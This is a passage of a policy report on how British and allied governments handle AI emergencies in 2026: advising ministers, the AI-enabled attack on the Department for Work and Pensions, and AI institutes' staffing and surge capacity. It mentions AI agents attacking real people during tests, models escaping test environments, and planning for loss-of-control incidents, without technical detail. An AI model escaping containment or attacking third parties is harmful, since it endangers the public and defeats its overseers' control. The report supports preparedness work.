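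If an attacker used an open-weight model, investigators may never find out which one. They may still catch the attacker, who has to receive a ransom or use the stolen secrets, because police and intelligence agencies can often trace that activity without knowing anything about the model.

Some investigations will need people with no other duties. In September 2026 Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member federal board that would investigate major cyber incidents and emerging risks from AI but have no regulatory powers. Such a board could spend months testing competing explanations, but the duty officer would still have to manage the first day without it.

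## Technical advice to ministers during a crisis

On the first day of a crisis, ministers face decisions that no duty officer can make, such as whether to close a public service or ask a company to switch off a model. An adviser tells them what the technical evidence supports, how sure the experts are, and what each response would probably do.

Advising ministers during a crisis is a different job from giving early warning, when the adviser usually has time to run another test before anyone gets hurt. It is also different from running the response. When a chemical plant is on fire, the fire commander decides where to send the crews, and a toxicologist tells ministers whether people downwind should stay indoors. Ministers have to weigh her advice against things she can't judge, such as whether people will obey an order to stay indoors. If she also commanded the crews, she would have little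 time for ministers' questions and would be assessing her own decisions.

### Questions for the first day

Ministers will probably ask much the same questions in any AI emergency. AISI could help answer all of them, but it would rarely be the best source.

| Question | Who can best answer it | What AISI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Is it still going on? | The victim and the NCSC | Whether an agent could carry on without its operator |
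| Can it spread? | The NCSC and other users of the same systems | How fast similar models have moved through test networks |
| Can the developer stop it? | The developer, once somebody has identified the model | Whether the attacker could switch to another model |
| What will happen if we act? | Whoever runs the affected service | How agents tend to react when someone blocks them |
| How sure are you? | Everyone who gives advice | The known faults of its own tests |

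AISI's test results can show how urgent a decision is. Suppose a department spots an intruder at 10 p.m. and ministers plan to meet at 9 a.m., eleven hours later. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on the simulated company in Zero Energy took just over five hours, and its median attack took 15.4 hours. An agent of that ability might finish before the meeting, even if human defenders slowed it down. An adviser who knew this would tell officials to disconnect the system that night.

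Whether a developer can stop an attack depends on the kind of model. Richard Wainwright, an executive at the security company Okta, told Infosecurity Magazine that everyone wants a "big red button" to turn off rogue agents. Developers of closed models have something like it. In June, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers within hours. But that also took the models away from anyone using them for defence, and an attacker could have moved to a competitor's model. No company can switch off an open-weight model that an attacker is running on their own computers. Ministers need to know all of this before they ask a chief executive for a shutdown.

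### COBR and SAGE

In a serious emergency, the British government coordinates its response through COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms where it meets. The Prime Minister or another minister chairs the meetings. Depending on the emergency, the other participants may include ministers from several departments, police chiefs and intelligence officials. One department normally leads the response.

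Scientific advice often reaches COBR through the government's chief scientific adviser. If an emergency needs more expertise than officials have, the government can convene the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). The group has no fixed membership, so officials can choose volcanologists for an ash cloud and epidemiologists for a pandemic. The chief scientific adviser usually chairs it and takes its conclusions to ministers.

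SAGE's work on the Fukushima nuclear accident is a good example of advice under uncertainty. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the plant, and ministers had to decide what to tell British people in Tokyo, about 240 km away. Because information from the plant was patchy, SAGE considered how far dangerous radiation would reach in a reasonable worst case. On 15 March John Beddington, the chief scientific adviser, told Britons in Tokyo that even in that case they wouldn't need to leave because of radiation. The Foreign Office soon advised them to consider leaving anyway, partly because transport, power and supplies might fail. The two pieces of advice were compatible because Beddington's covered only radiation, and the Foreign Office had to consider other risks too.

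A similar method could work for a cyberattack. Advisers might not know who was responsible, but they could describe a reasonable worst case in which the attackers still had access and could reach the payment system. Ministers could then decide which systems to disconnect without waiting for the investigation to finish.

In an attack on a government department, the NCSC is the natural chief technical adviser because it knows about networks and attackers. AISI could answer the NCSC's questions about AI models, and ministers would hear one combined account. If an agent had escaped from a developer's test, or a model had started giving people usable instructions for a weapon, AISI should brief ministers itself, because most of the questions would be about the model. SAGE would probably take too long to assemble for the first night, but it could bring in university specialists if the emergency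 lasted for weeks.

Security clearance rules may keep some of AISI's experts out of crisis meetings, a problem that Peter Wallich, a former senior AI risk adviser at the institute, describes in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Wallich and a colleague developed training on frontier AI that has reached more than 400 civil servants, so some of the officials in those meetings may know what questions to ask.

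### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. It makes about 2.5 million regular payments a day, worth around £1.3 billion, according to LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack*. The timeline covers the first week after the department noticed the intrusion.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
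|---|---|
| Thursday 26 November | The department detects an incident at night and begins taking online services down |
| Friday 27 November | It announces the disruption and notifies the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection |
| Saturday 28 November | It confirms a deliberate attempt to gain unauthorised access |
| Monday 30 November | It puts 600 extra staff on its helplines, and Burnham tells MPs that AI tools enabled the attack |
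| Wednesday 2 December | The online platform for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, returns with some functions missing |
| Thursday 3 December | A minister tells Parliament that the department has not estimated the cost |

The department closed the services itself as a precaution, including the portals for the state pension, Universal Credit and personal independence payment, a disability benefit. Burnham told MPs that the government had been ready for this and had followed a "well-rehearsed plan", according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. The closure began on the evening the attack was detected, which supports his claim. By contrast, the health service had never rehearsed for a national attack when WannaCry struck in 2017.

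Most of the harm the public could see therefore came from the response. The response may still have been right, since an intruder with more time might have done much worse. Ministers will face this trade-off in many cyberattacks, and they need advice on both the harm a response would cause and the harm it could prevent. Regular payments continued during the closure. IBTimes UK's *DWP Promises Funds Will Be 'Paid as Normal' After Cyber Attack* reports that Pat McFadden, the Work and Pensions Secretary, said the department cleared payments several days in advance. That must have made it easier to close the portals than to stop the payment system.

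Some claimants still suffered. Jacob Dwight, a 21-year-old from Stockport, told the BBC he feared losing a quarter of his income because he couldn't log in to explain why he had missed a meeting. The department promised not to penalise people for appointments or updates they missed because of the attack. An official who knows how benefits work would foresee this problem, but an AI specialist probably wouldn't, so there is good reason to have both in the meeting.

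Deciding when to reopen is as hard as deciding to close. McFadden refused to set a date, and the department argued in *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* that restoring services too quickly could create a much bigger risk. Universal Credit's platform came back six days after the detection, although people making new claims still couldn't verify their identity documents online. AISI could help at this stage by having a frontier model attack an isolated copy of the repaired service before the public used it. The government's cyber coordination centre has already used such models to look for flaws in public sector systems.

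### What ministers said and what remained unknown

Burnham became more certain during a single answer to MPs. He first said that the attack's speed and nature "does indicate" the use of AI tools. Martin reports that he later said, "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". Downing Street's written account the same day said only that the evidence "suggested" an AI-enabled attack, and McFadden told the Commons that his department believed it was one.

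These statements can't all express the same level of confidence. Martin notes that the government didn't say which agency made the assessment, or whether AI had helped human hackers or an AI agent had carried out the attack itself. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) rightly cautions against treating the assessment as a completed forensic finding. By early December the government had not published technical evidence for the assessment or named an AI model.

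Ministers did not identify the attacker either. Associated Press (2026) reported that the authorities hadn't determined who was responsible by 30 November, and a minister later refused to rule out a state. On the Friday Downing Street had said there was no evidence that a "malicious actor" had targeted other departments, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). Burnham nevertheless ordered a review of every department's defences on the Monday. This was sensible because one day is a short time to search the whole government for an intruder.

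The department also said repeatedly that it had "no evidence" of customer data loss, while still investigating whether anyone had accessed or removed information. How reassuring that is depends on how hard investigators have looked. Suppose they start by thinking there is an even chance that the attacker copied personal data. If their search so far had only a 10% chance of detecting any copying, finding nothing lowers the probability to

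(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%.

If a problem is initially judged 50% likely and a search has a 90% chance of detecting it, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 9%. An adviser who tells a minister that there is no evidence should therefore also say how much of the search is finished.

Lilian Greenwood, answering for the department in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), said its immediate priority was to restore services. The cost is still unknown, so outsiders can't yet judge whether closing so many services was worth it.

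The department said it worked on the attack with the NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which coordinates responses across departments. It did not mention AISI. Burnham talked to AISI during those days, and its directors wrote to him on the Sunday, but the published accounts of those exchanges concern the future of AI rather than the intrusion. 10 Downing Street did not mention COBR or SAGE in its account of the response. AISI may have helped privately, but the government has not said what, if anything, it contributed.

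AISI's help may not have mattered much on the first night, because the department would presumably have closed its portals whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent. Knowing that AI was involved becomes more useful later, for example if it leads investigators to a developer whose records show what else the attacker did.

### Saying how sure you are

Burnham conveyed the doubt in the AISI directors' letter better than the doubt in the assessment of the attack. He read out the directors' words "though remain highly uncertain" as part of their conclusion, but when he described the attack, apparently in his own words, "indicate" became "confirming" within minutes. The lesson for advisers is to write the sentence they want a minister to say, with the doubt included. Press reports can still weaken that doubt, as when the Associated Press paraphrased the directors' "highly uncertain" as "not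 certain".

British intelligence analysts reduce this problem with a shared scale, the probability yardstick, which gives a range for each phrase. "Likely" means roughly 55–75%, and "a realistic possibility" roughly 40–50%. The NCSC said in November that AI-powered malware was "highly likely" to feature in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028, which on this scale means roughly 80–90%. AISI would do well to use the same scale in a crisis, because ministers may hear from AISI and the NCSC in the same meeting.

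Advisers should also state the evidence behind a probability and when they expect to know more. A minister who hears "likely, based on six hours of network records" can expect revisions, and if she is told "we'll know more by noon", she can judge whether her decision can wait until then.

### When the experts disagree

Two honest teams can reach different conclusions from the same logs. SAGE normally gives ministers an agreed view. During the Covid-19 pandemic, several university groups ran separate models, and scientists then combined the results. Comparing independent estimates helps catch errors, but a combined figure can hide a disagreement that ministers should know about.

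Disagreement between advisers often doesn't affect the decision. Suppose closing a service would cost £4 million and would prevent a £20 million loss if an intruder is still inside. Closing it is worthwhile if the probability of an intruder is above 20%. If the NCSC says 30% and AISI says 80%, both estimates are above that threshold. If the NCSC instead says 10%, its estimate is below the threshold. The average of the two, 45%, is still above it, but the minister should first ask why the NCSC disagrees, because it may know that the suspicious traffic came from an authorised test.

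Someone has to present this disagreement to ministers fairly. An adviser with a private line to the Prime Minister, like the one AISI's chief technology officer was given in 2025, can give advice quickly, but nobody else can correct it. In a crisis, the adviser should therefore repeat any private advice to COBR as soon as possible.

### Depending on the developer

If a crisis involves a closed model, its developer will often know more than any official, and will also have the most to lose from what an assessment finds. BP was in this position in 2010, when its well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The company first estimated the leak at about 1,000 barrels a day, and its eventual fines would depend partly on how much oil escaped. US officials soon raised the estimate to 5,000 and used that figure for about a month. Government scientists later concluded that the well had initially leaked about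 62,000 barrels a day. In 2012, BP pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over its statements about the flow rate.

AI developers can also be wrong in good faith. OpenAI and Anthropic both published explanations of their agents' behaviour in July that investigators, or the company itself, revised within weeks. A minister who had relied on the first explanation would have had to change the government's response.

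An adviser can reduce this dependence by asking the developer for facts before conclusions: which version of the model ran, when it made its last request, which safeguards were on, and what happened when engineers blocked the account. AISI could check some of the answers by running the same version. Its staff would also recognise an evasive answer sooner than most officials would. On 28 November Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about what they were seeing in their research. If either company's model were at the centre of an emergency, someone from AISI should be on such a call.

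### Defending an earlier judgement

An institute that tested a model before release may later have to advise on an attack that used it. If its staff judged the model's safeguards adequate, they have a reason to look for an explanation other than a failure of those safeguards. Officials in other fields have given in to the same temptation. During the epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease, British ministers and officials spent years reassuring the public that beef was safe. In March 1996 they had to announce that the disease was probably linked to deaths in people. Lord Phillips' inquiry concluded in 2000 that the campaign of reassurance had been a mistake.

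An institute that has warned for months about AI-assisted attacks may also be too quick to see AI in an ambiguous one, because that would prove it right. Politicians have a similar incentive, and Burnham cited the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions when he argued for stronger defences. The public can't check his assessment while the agency behind it stays anonymous, though none of this shows that the assessment was wrong.

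AISI could reduce both risks by choosing a crisis adviser who had not worked on the model's earlier test, and by giving ministers the findings from that test alongside the new advice. In some cases, another body should advise ministers instead. When AISI's own agents attacked real people in July, AISI had the best evidence of what had happened, but another body, such as the NCSC, should have told ministers how serious the incident was.

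### Plans for AI emergencies

Britain started planning for such an emergency six weeks before the attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Kanishka Narayan announced in a speech on 12 October that AISI, the NCSC and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would "develop robust ways" to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. Tech.eu's account of the speech mentions only AISI and the NCSC.

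The government had not announced a result by early December, though it might include one in the National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December. The rehearsed plan that Burnham mentioned to MPs seems to have been for cyberattacks in general. Even a plan for agents might not have covered this attack if a person was directing the AI tools.

The hardest part may be deciding who is in charge. The Foreign Secretary is responsible for GCHQ, which includes the NCSC, while the other two bodies answer to other ministers. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, runs a separate programme on defences against cyberattacks. A useful plan would name one person who can ask a developer to stop a model and another who can take a public service offline, at any hour.

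A 2016 directive from President Obama divides responsibility for major cyber incidents in the United States. The FBI leads the pursuit of the attackers, the Department of Homeland Security leads the help for victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supports both with intelligence. The directive predates AI institutes and so gives them no role. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 began to fill this gap by calling for federal cyber playbooks under which security officials would consult the American centre, then called CAISI, where appropriate. It also called for the centre to help include AI in incident teams' standards and equipment, including the portable kits they take to a victim's site.

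Since 2023, Australia's National Cyber Security Coordinator has coordinated the government's response to major incidents, while the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's counterpart to GCHQ, provides technical help. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's notice came far too late for officials to stop the agent, but they still had to establish what it had accessed. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that officials have said they know of no access to personal medical records and have no evidence of a wider compromise.

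Researchers had asked for more detailed plans well before these incidents. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith, Katzke and colleagues (2024) examined how well the US government could detect, prevent and respond to three emergencies: a powerful model escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a model's weights, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The breach of Hugging Face was a milder version of the first. It exposed a gap in detection, since US officials aren't known to have learned of OpenAI's role before the public did.

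*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (RAND Europe, 2025) dealt with detecting such incidents, escalating them to people with authority, and containing them. It called for shared definitions and for procedures that governments and developers settle in advance. Governments have made most progress on definitions, and the United States produced one for control incidents in October 2026. On escalation, the US government was still designing its reporting process that autumn. Britain promised in October to work on containment, and it can build on AISI's experience of stopping its own agents in July.

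## Staff, money and the ability to expand in an emergency

The institutes have few people to carry out an emergency plan. The best funded, the AI Security Institute (AISI), says it has a budget of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. DSIT (2026), the technology department that housed AISI until July, set aside £240 million for it over the four financial years from April 2026, an average of £60 million a year. That money comes from the department's research budget, so spending from elsewhere may explain the difference.

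CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press. At $1.33 to the pound, £60 million is about eight times the American figure and £66 million is nearly nine times, so the reported numbers are consistent, though the American one rests on press reports. Congress allowed up to $10 million when it first funded the centre in 2024, so its budget seems not to have grown since.

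The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026, gives a much larger figure for AISI, £360 million, which must cover several years. In October the government promised AISI a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which doesn't give the period. If the money covers the same four years, AISI's average budget would rise from £60 million to £90 million a year.

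| Body | Money per year | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £60–66 million before the October increase | More than 100 technical staff |
| CAISSI | $10 million (about £7.5 million) | Unclear; borrows experts from more than 10 agencies |
| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | More than 125 in 2025, many of them not technical |
| Canada's institute | C$10 million (about £5 million) | Unclear; outside researchers do much of the work |

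The European figure comes from the Commission itself and includes the lawyers, economists and policy staff who apply the AI Act. In 2024, Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. That is nearly as much per year as America's CAISI receives, although most leading developers are American.

### Pay, computing power and leadership

In 2025 AISI advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year. Leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times that. US federal pay rules cap most civil servants' salaries at just under $200,000. Cavanaugh and Camilleri still credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government, so pay isn't all that matters to these recruits. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team (the staff who attack models to find weaknesses), chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco.

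AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, but it shares the machines with researchers across the country and may not be able to use all of it on a given day. Access to computing matters most for testing open-weight models, which testers can run themselves. Closed models usually run on the developer's machines, and the cost of testing them can be modest. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price of $168 a run, 12 runs of the hardest cyber test would cost about $2,000.

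CAISI has had three people in charge since April 2026. The first, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted days. The Associated Press reports that he was fired, while Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* says the White House asked him to resign. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has been acting director since. A developer with an emergency would therefore deal with a director who also runs NIST.

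The June Hindustan Times article also partly explains CAISI's missing reports. It cites unnamed people who said that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out Trump's executive order. Such an instruction could also make hiring harder, since researchers generally like to publish.

AISI has changed directors too. Adam Beaumont was still interim director in June, and by November Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were signing letters as directors. Its technical leadership has been steadier. Jade Leung was chief technology officer by May 2024 and Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist by October 2024, and both still held those posts in June 2026.

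### Average capacity and surge capacity

Average capacity is how much work an institute gets through in an ordinary month. Surge capacity is the extra skilled staff, computing power and authority it can use within hours or days. A hospital with every bed full has a high average capacity, but it can't take thirty casualties from a coach crash unless it sends other patients home.

AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. That is fast, but AISI knew the model was coming and had the tests and staff ready, so it is evidence of routine capacity rather than the ability to expand in an emergency. The number of models an institute has tested is even weaker evidence of how it would handle an unexpected call on a Saturday night.

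In an emergency, somebody must have the authority to cancel leave, stop a test or let an outsider into the building without waiting for a committee. This is easy to overlook because it costs almost nothing. In its annual accounts, DSIT listed "an absence of tested plans" for major incidents among its principal risks for the second year running. The entry covers the whole department rather than AISI specifically, and DSIT said its principal risks had not materialised overall.

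### A rota for 12 specialists

A hypothetical institute has 12 cyber specialists. Each works five eight-hour shifts a week, which gives the institute 60 person-days. Four specialists are testing one unreleased model, four are testing another, and four are building new tests. AISI's real teams may not be much larger. Its website lists seven research areas, and 100 people split evenly among them would be about 14 per area.

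If an AI agent breaks into a public service, the government may want two specialists on duty at all times, one to read the agent's records and one to answer officials' questions. A week has 21 eight-hour shifts, so filling both posts takes 42 shifts. At five shifts each, that requires more than eight people working full time.

| Person-days in the week | No incident | One incident | Two incidents |
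|---|---|---|---|
| Testing model A | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| Testing model B | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Building new tests | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Incident cover | 0 | 42 | 84 |
| Total needed | 60 | 60 | 84 |
| Total available | 60 | 60 | 60 |

To cover one incident, the institute stops building tests and suspends its work on model B. That frees 40 person-days, and the other two come from its work on model A. In the earlier example of a 14-day test window, a week's interruption means the minister hears about model B on day 13 instead of day six. An eight-day repair programme would then finish a week after the model's release. The lost week of test-building causes harm later, when a stronger model arrives before the new tests are ready.

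A second incident of the same size raises the demand to 84 person-days, 24 more than the team has even if it drops everything else. To meet it, all 12 specialists would have to work eight hours a day, seven days a week, and nobody could fall ill. They might manage this for a few days, but people that tired will miss things in long records.

The institute could save staff time by assigning two specialists to the day shift and one to each of the other shifts. Each incident would then take 28 person-days, and two would take 56. That would leave four person-days to spare, but if one specialist were off sick for the week, the institute would lose five and be unable to cover both incidents fully.

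If serious incidents started at random about once a month and each lasted two weeks, a second would start before the first ended about 37% of the time. Real incidents probably overlap more often, because so many organisations run the same software. The Straits Times reports that on 22 October 2026 governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

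### Why money works slowly

The government can announce £120 million quickly, but AISI can spend it only as fast as it finds suitable people. The institute's technical team had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, according to AISI, and had passed 100 people by spring 2026. That is a net gain of about three a month, which is quick for a civil service body. At that rate, hiring the five extra specialists needed on the rota for a second incident would take about seven weeks, even if the institute hired no one else. New recruits may then wait months for security clearance, and existing staff have to stop testing to train them.

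The October package included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab to detect and track biological threats. AISI's chemistry and biology team will presumably also have to compete with the lab for specialists.

Many of the best candidates come from the companies whose models they'd be testing. Leung used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and Irving has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This experience is useful because someone who has worked in a developer's security team knows which records to ask for. But a former employee may still own shares in the company, have friends there, or be inclined to believe its account.

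The usual remedy is for that person to sell the shares and stay out of cases involving the old employer. An institute can manage this in ordinary times, but if three of the 12 specialists in the example had come from the company at the centre of the incident, the other nine could supply only 45 person-days. Covering the incident would leave three person-days for all other work.

CAISSI's experience in April suggests that a government can also go too far. Some officials thought that the new director lost his job because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, his former employer, according to Hindustan Times. If so, his removal may discourage other company researchers from joining.

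More money doesn't make tests much faster to build either. The AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in 2024 that its staff had spent "thousands of hours" building its first sets of tests. Zero Energy took five months to build, and models solved it at the first attempt. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which means it grows by a factor of about 2.1 in five months. A test that takes five months to build must therefore use tasks more than twice as long as models can complete when work starts, or it will be too easy when it's ready.

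Some of AISI's older tests had already reached this point by May. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the longest task in one set would take a human expert 12 hours, which is too short to show where the newest models start to fail. AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, partly to keep results comparable over time. Without the cap, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate the limit of their ability. Hiring more testers won't show an institute in this position how capable a model is until somebody builds a harder test.

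### When safer testing means slower testing

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its own agents attacked real people in July 2026. It was able to resume most of its testing at the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI noticed the incident on 28 July and reported it in August, so the pause lasted between four and nine weeks.

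Several AISI teams worked on the repairs, with support from the NCSC. They made three changes, and each has a cost:

- Agents now have tighter limits on internet access. AISI had given them access because a real attacker would have it, so the new limits could make some tests less realistic and their scores too low.
- Staff or software monitor evaluations as they run. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours, so a human monitor would need more than five shifts to follow one from start to finish.
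- AISI has reassessed how it designs its tests and the environments they run in, which takes time from the people who would otherwise build new ones.

AISI continued some testing during the pause. It tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's release on 3 September, and later that month published results from simulated attacks. But the pause overlapped with the dispute over Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which AISI didn't receive when the model launched on 1 September. For most of September, AISI couldn't have run its highest-risk cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 even if Anthropic had supplied it.

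The pause was still justified. An institute that lets its agents attack third parties may lose developers' trust and, as a result, access to the models it needs to test. A second such incident would probably have delayed AISI's work by more than nine weeks. AISI could have lost less time by building live monitoring in advance. It describes the work as a first phase, so its staff will have to keep dividing their time.

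### Where extra people could come from

A reserve list names outside specialists who have agreed to help in an emergency. Preparing them is harder than listing them, because the institute has to get them security clearance, check their financial interests, arrange for their employers to release them, give them accounts on its systems, and practise with them. No AI institute appears to have announced such a list.

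Cyber defence has some precedents. Estonia suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007 and later formed a volunteer cyber unit within its Defence League, whose members keep their ordinary jobs and train together. Since 2017, Britain's NCSC has brought in company staff part-time through its Industry 100 scheme, while their employers continue to pay them. These people already have clearance and know how the organisation works, so they could help from the first night of an emergency. An AI version would have more trouble with conflicts of interest, because so few companies employ people with the relevant expertise.

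Secondments from other government bodies avoid most of that trouble. Officials from the NCSC or the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory usually have clearance already, and AISI's criminal misuse team works jointly with the Home Office. The NCSC's help after the July incident is the best evidence that such arrangements work, though it came over weeks rather than hours. But in a national cyberattack the NCSC will need all its own staff, so AISI could more safely count on borrowing cyber specialists for an incident that isn't mainly about cyber. The two bodies should agree beforehand which staff each would get, and who decides if both want the same person.

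Outside evaluators can add people with the right skills, and METR's six days inside OpenAI showed that an independent group can get useful results quickly. But there are only a few such organisations, and in an emergency they'll be busy at the same time as everyone else. METR also went on to investigate Anthropic's breaches, a job of at least eight weeks. The European Commission advertised contracts worth about €9 million in 2025 for help with evaluating general-purpose models. Advance contracts like these could save weeks if they include a commitment to help in emergencies.

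Organisations that rely on the same contractor are also exposed to the same mistakes. After several developers disclosed this summer that models had escaped from test environments, the testing company Irregular said that its customers' cases stemmed from one faulty evaluation scenario. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that clients should be able to ask later whether a fault affected their own tests, and that evaluators should keep the records needed to answer. Governments should include both terms in any emergency contract, because nobody will have time to inspect a contractor's set-up during a crisis.

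Bringing in more outsiders also adds to the risk of leaks, particularly if an institute opens its systems to contractors in a hurry. A RUSI study found that the risks of outsiders' access "remain poorly mapped and inadequately standardised", according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

### Help from allied institutes

Allied institutes could be especially useful at night. In December, 10 p.m. in London is 9 a.m. in Sydney. If Australian testers covered London's night shift in the rota example, they would take on 14 of the 42 person-days that each incident needs. The British team, which has 60 person-days, could then handle two incidents with 56. But covering the night shift for both would occupy nearly six Australians full time, perhaps most of a small institute's cyber staff.

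Britain and the United States have run several joint tests of AI models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and Kimi K3 in 2026. Those tests show that two teams can share technical work, but they were planned, and neither team was handling an incident at the time. Britain's 2026 agreement with Australia allows for staff exchanges, which would help people learn each other's systems before an emergency.

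Institutes can borrow staff from each other more easily when they use the same software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. AISI released more of its tools in June as an Engineering Playbook. The international network, whose ten members include the European Union, Kenya and Singapore, completed its first guidance on best practice in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

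The agreements would also have to cover secrecy, because a visiting tester who knows Inspect perfectly is little help if she isn't allowed to read the victim's logs. Mutual aid can also add to the workload. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to AI companies, and 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* says the institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset. The government should say which of these jobs AISI may drop in an emergency.

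### What software and computing can add

Automated evaluation saves staff time most reliably on tests that already exist. AISI has published a tool called optstop, which repeats a test only until the estimate is precise enough. Suppose testers plan 12 runs, and officials need to know only whether a model succeeds more than 70% of the time. A model with a true success rate of exactly 70% would succeed nine times in a row only about 4% of the time, so if the first nine runs all succeed, testers could reasonably stop there. They would save a quarter of the computing and have fewer records to read.

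Automation can also create work. The government's two pilots with frontier AI found more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. At half an hour each, checking 1,000 of them would take specialists more than 62 person-days, which is over a week's work for the whole team in the example. An institute should test its automated tools on old incidents with known answers, so that staff know before a crisis how much checking the tools' results need.

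Priority computing helps when specialists are available to use it and many runs can go at the same time, such as when testers need to find out overnight whether an open-weight model can repeat an attack. AISI already has priority on the national machines, but there's little public evidence of how quickly it can interrupt other users. It would need a written right to do so, along with copies of the main open-weight models already installed in a secure part of the machine. For closed models, it needs each developer to promise to keep old versions available and lift the usual limits on use.

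The simplest reserve is a few employees whose ordinary work can wait. If five extra specialists each cost £150,000 a year, including overheads, the total would be £750,000, or about 1% of AISI's budget. They could respond to an incident without interrupting a model test, and improve tools the rest of the time. Managers would have to avoid assigning them to urgent evaluations, which will be difficult when developers release new models every few weeks.
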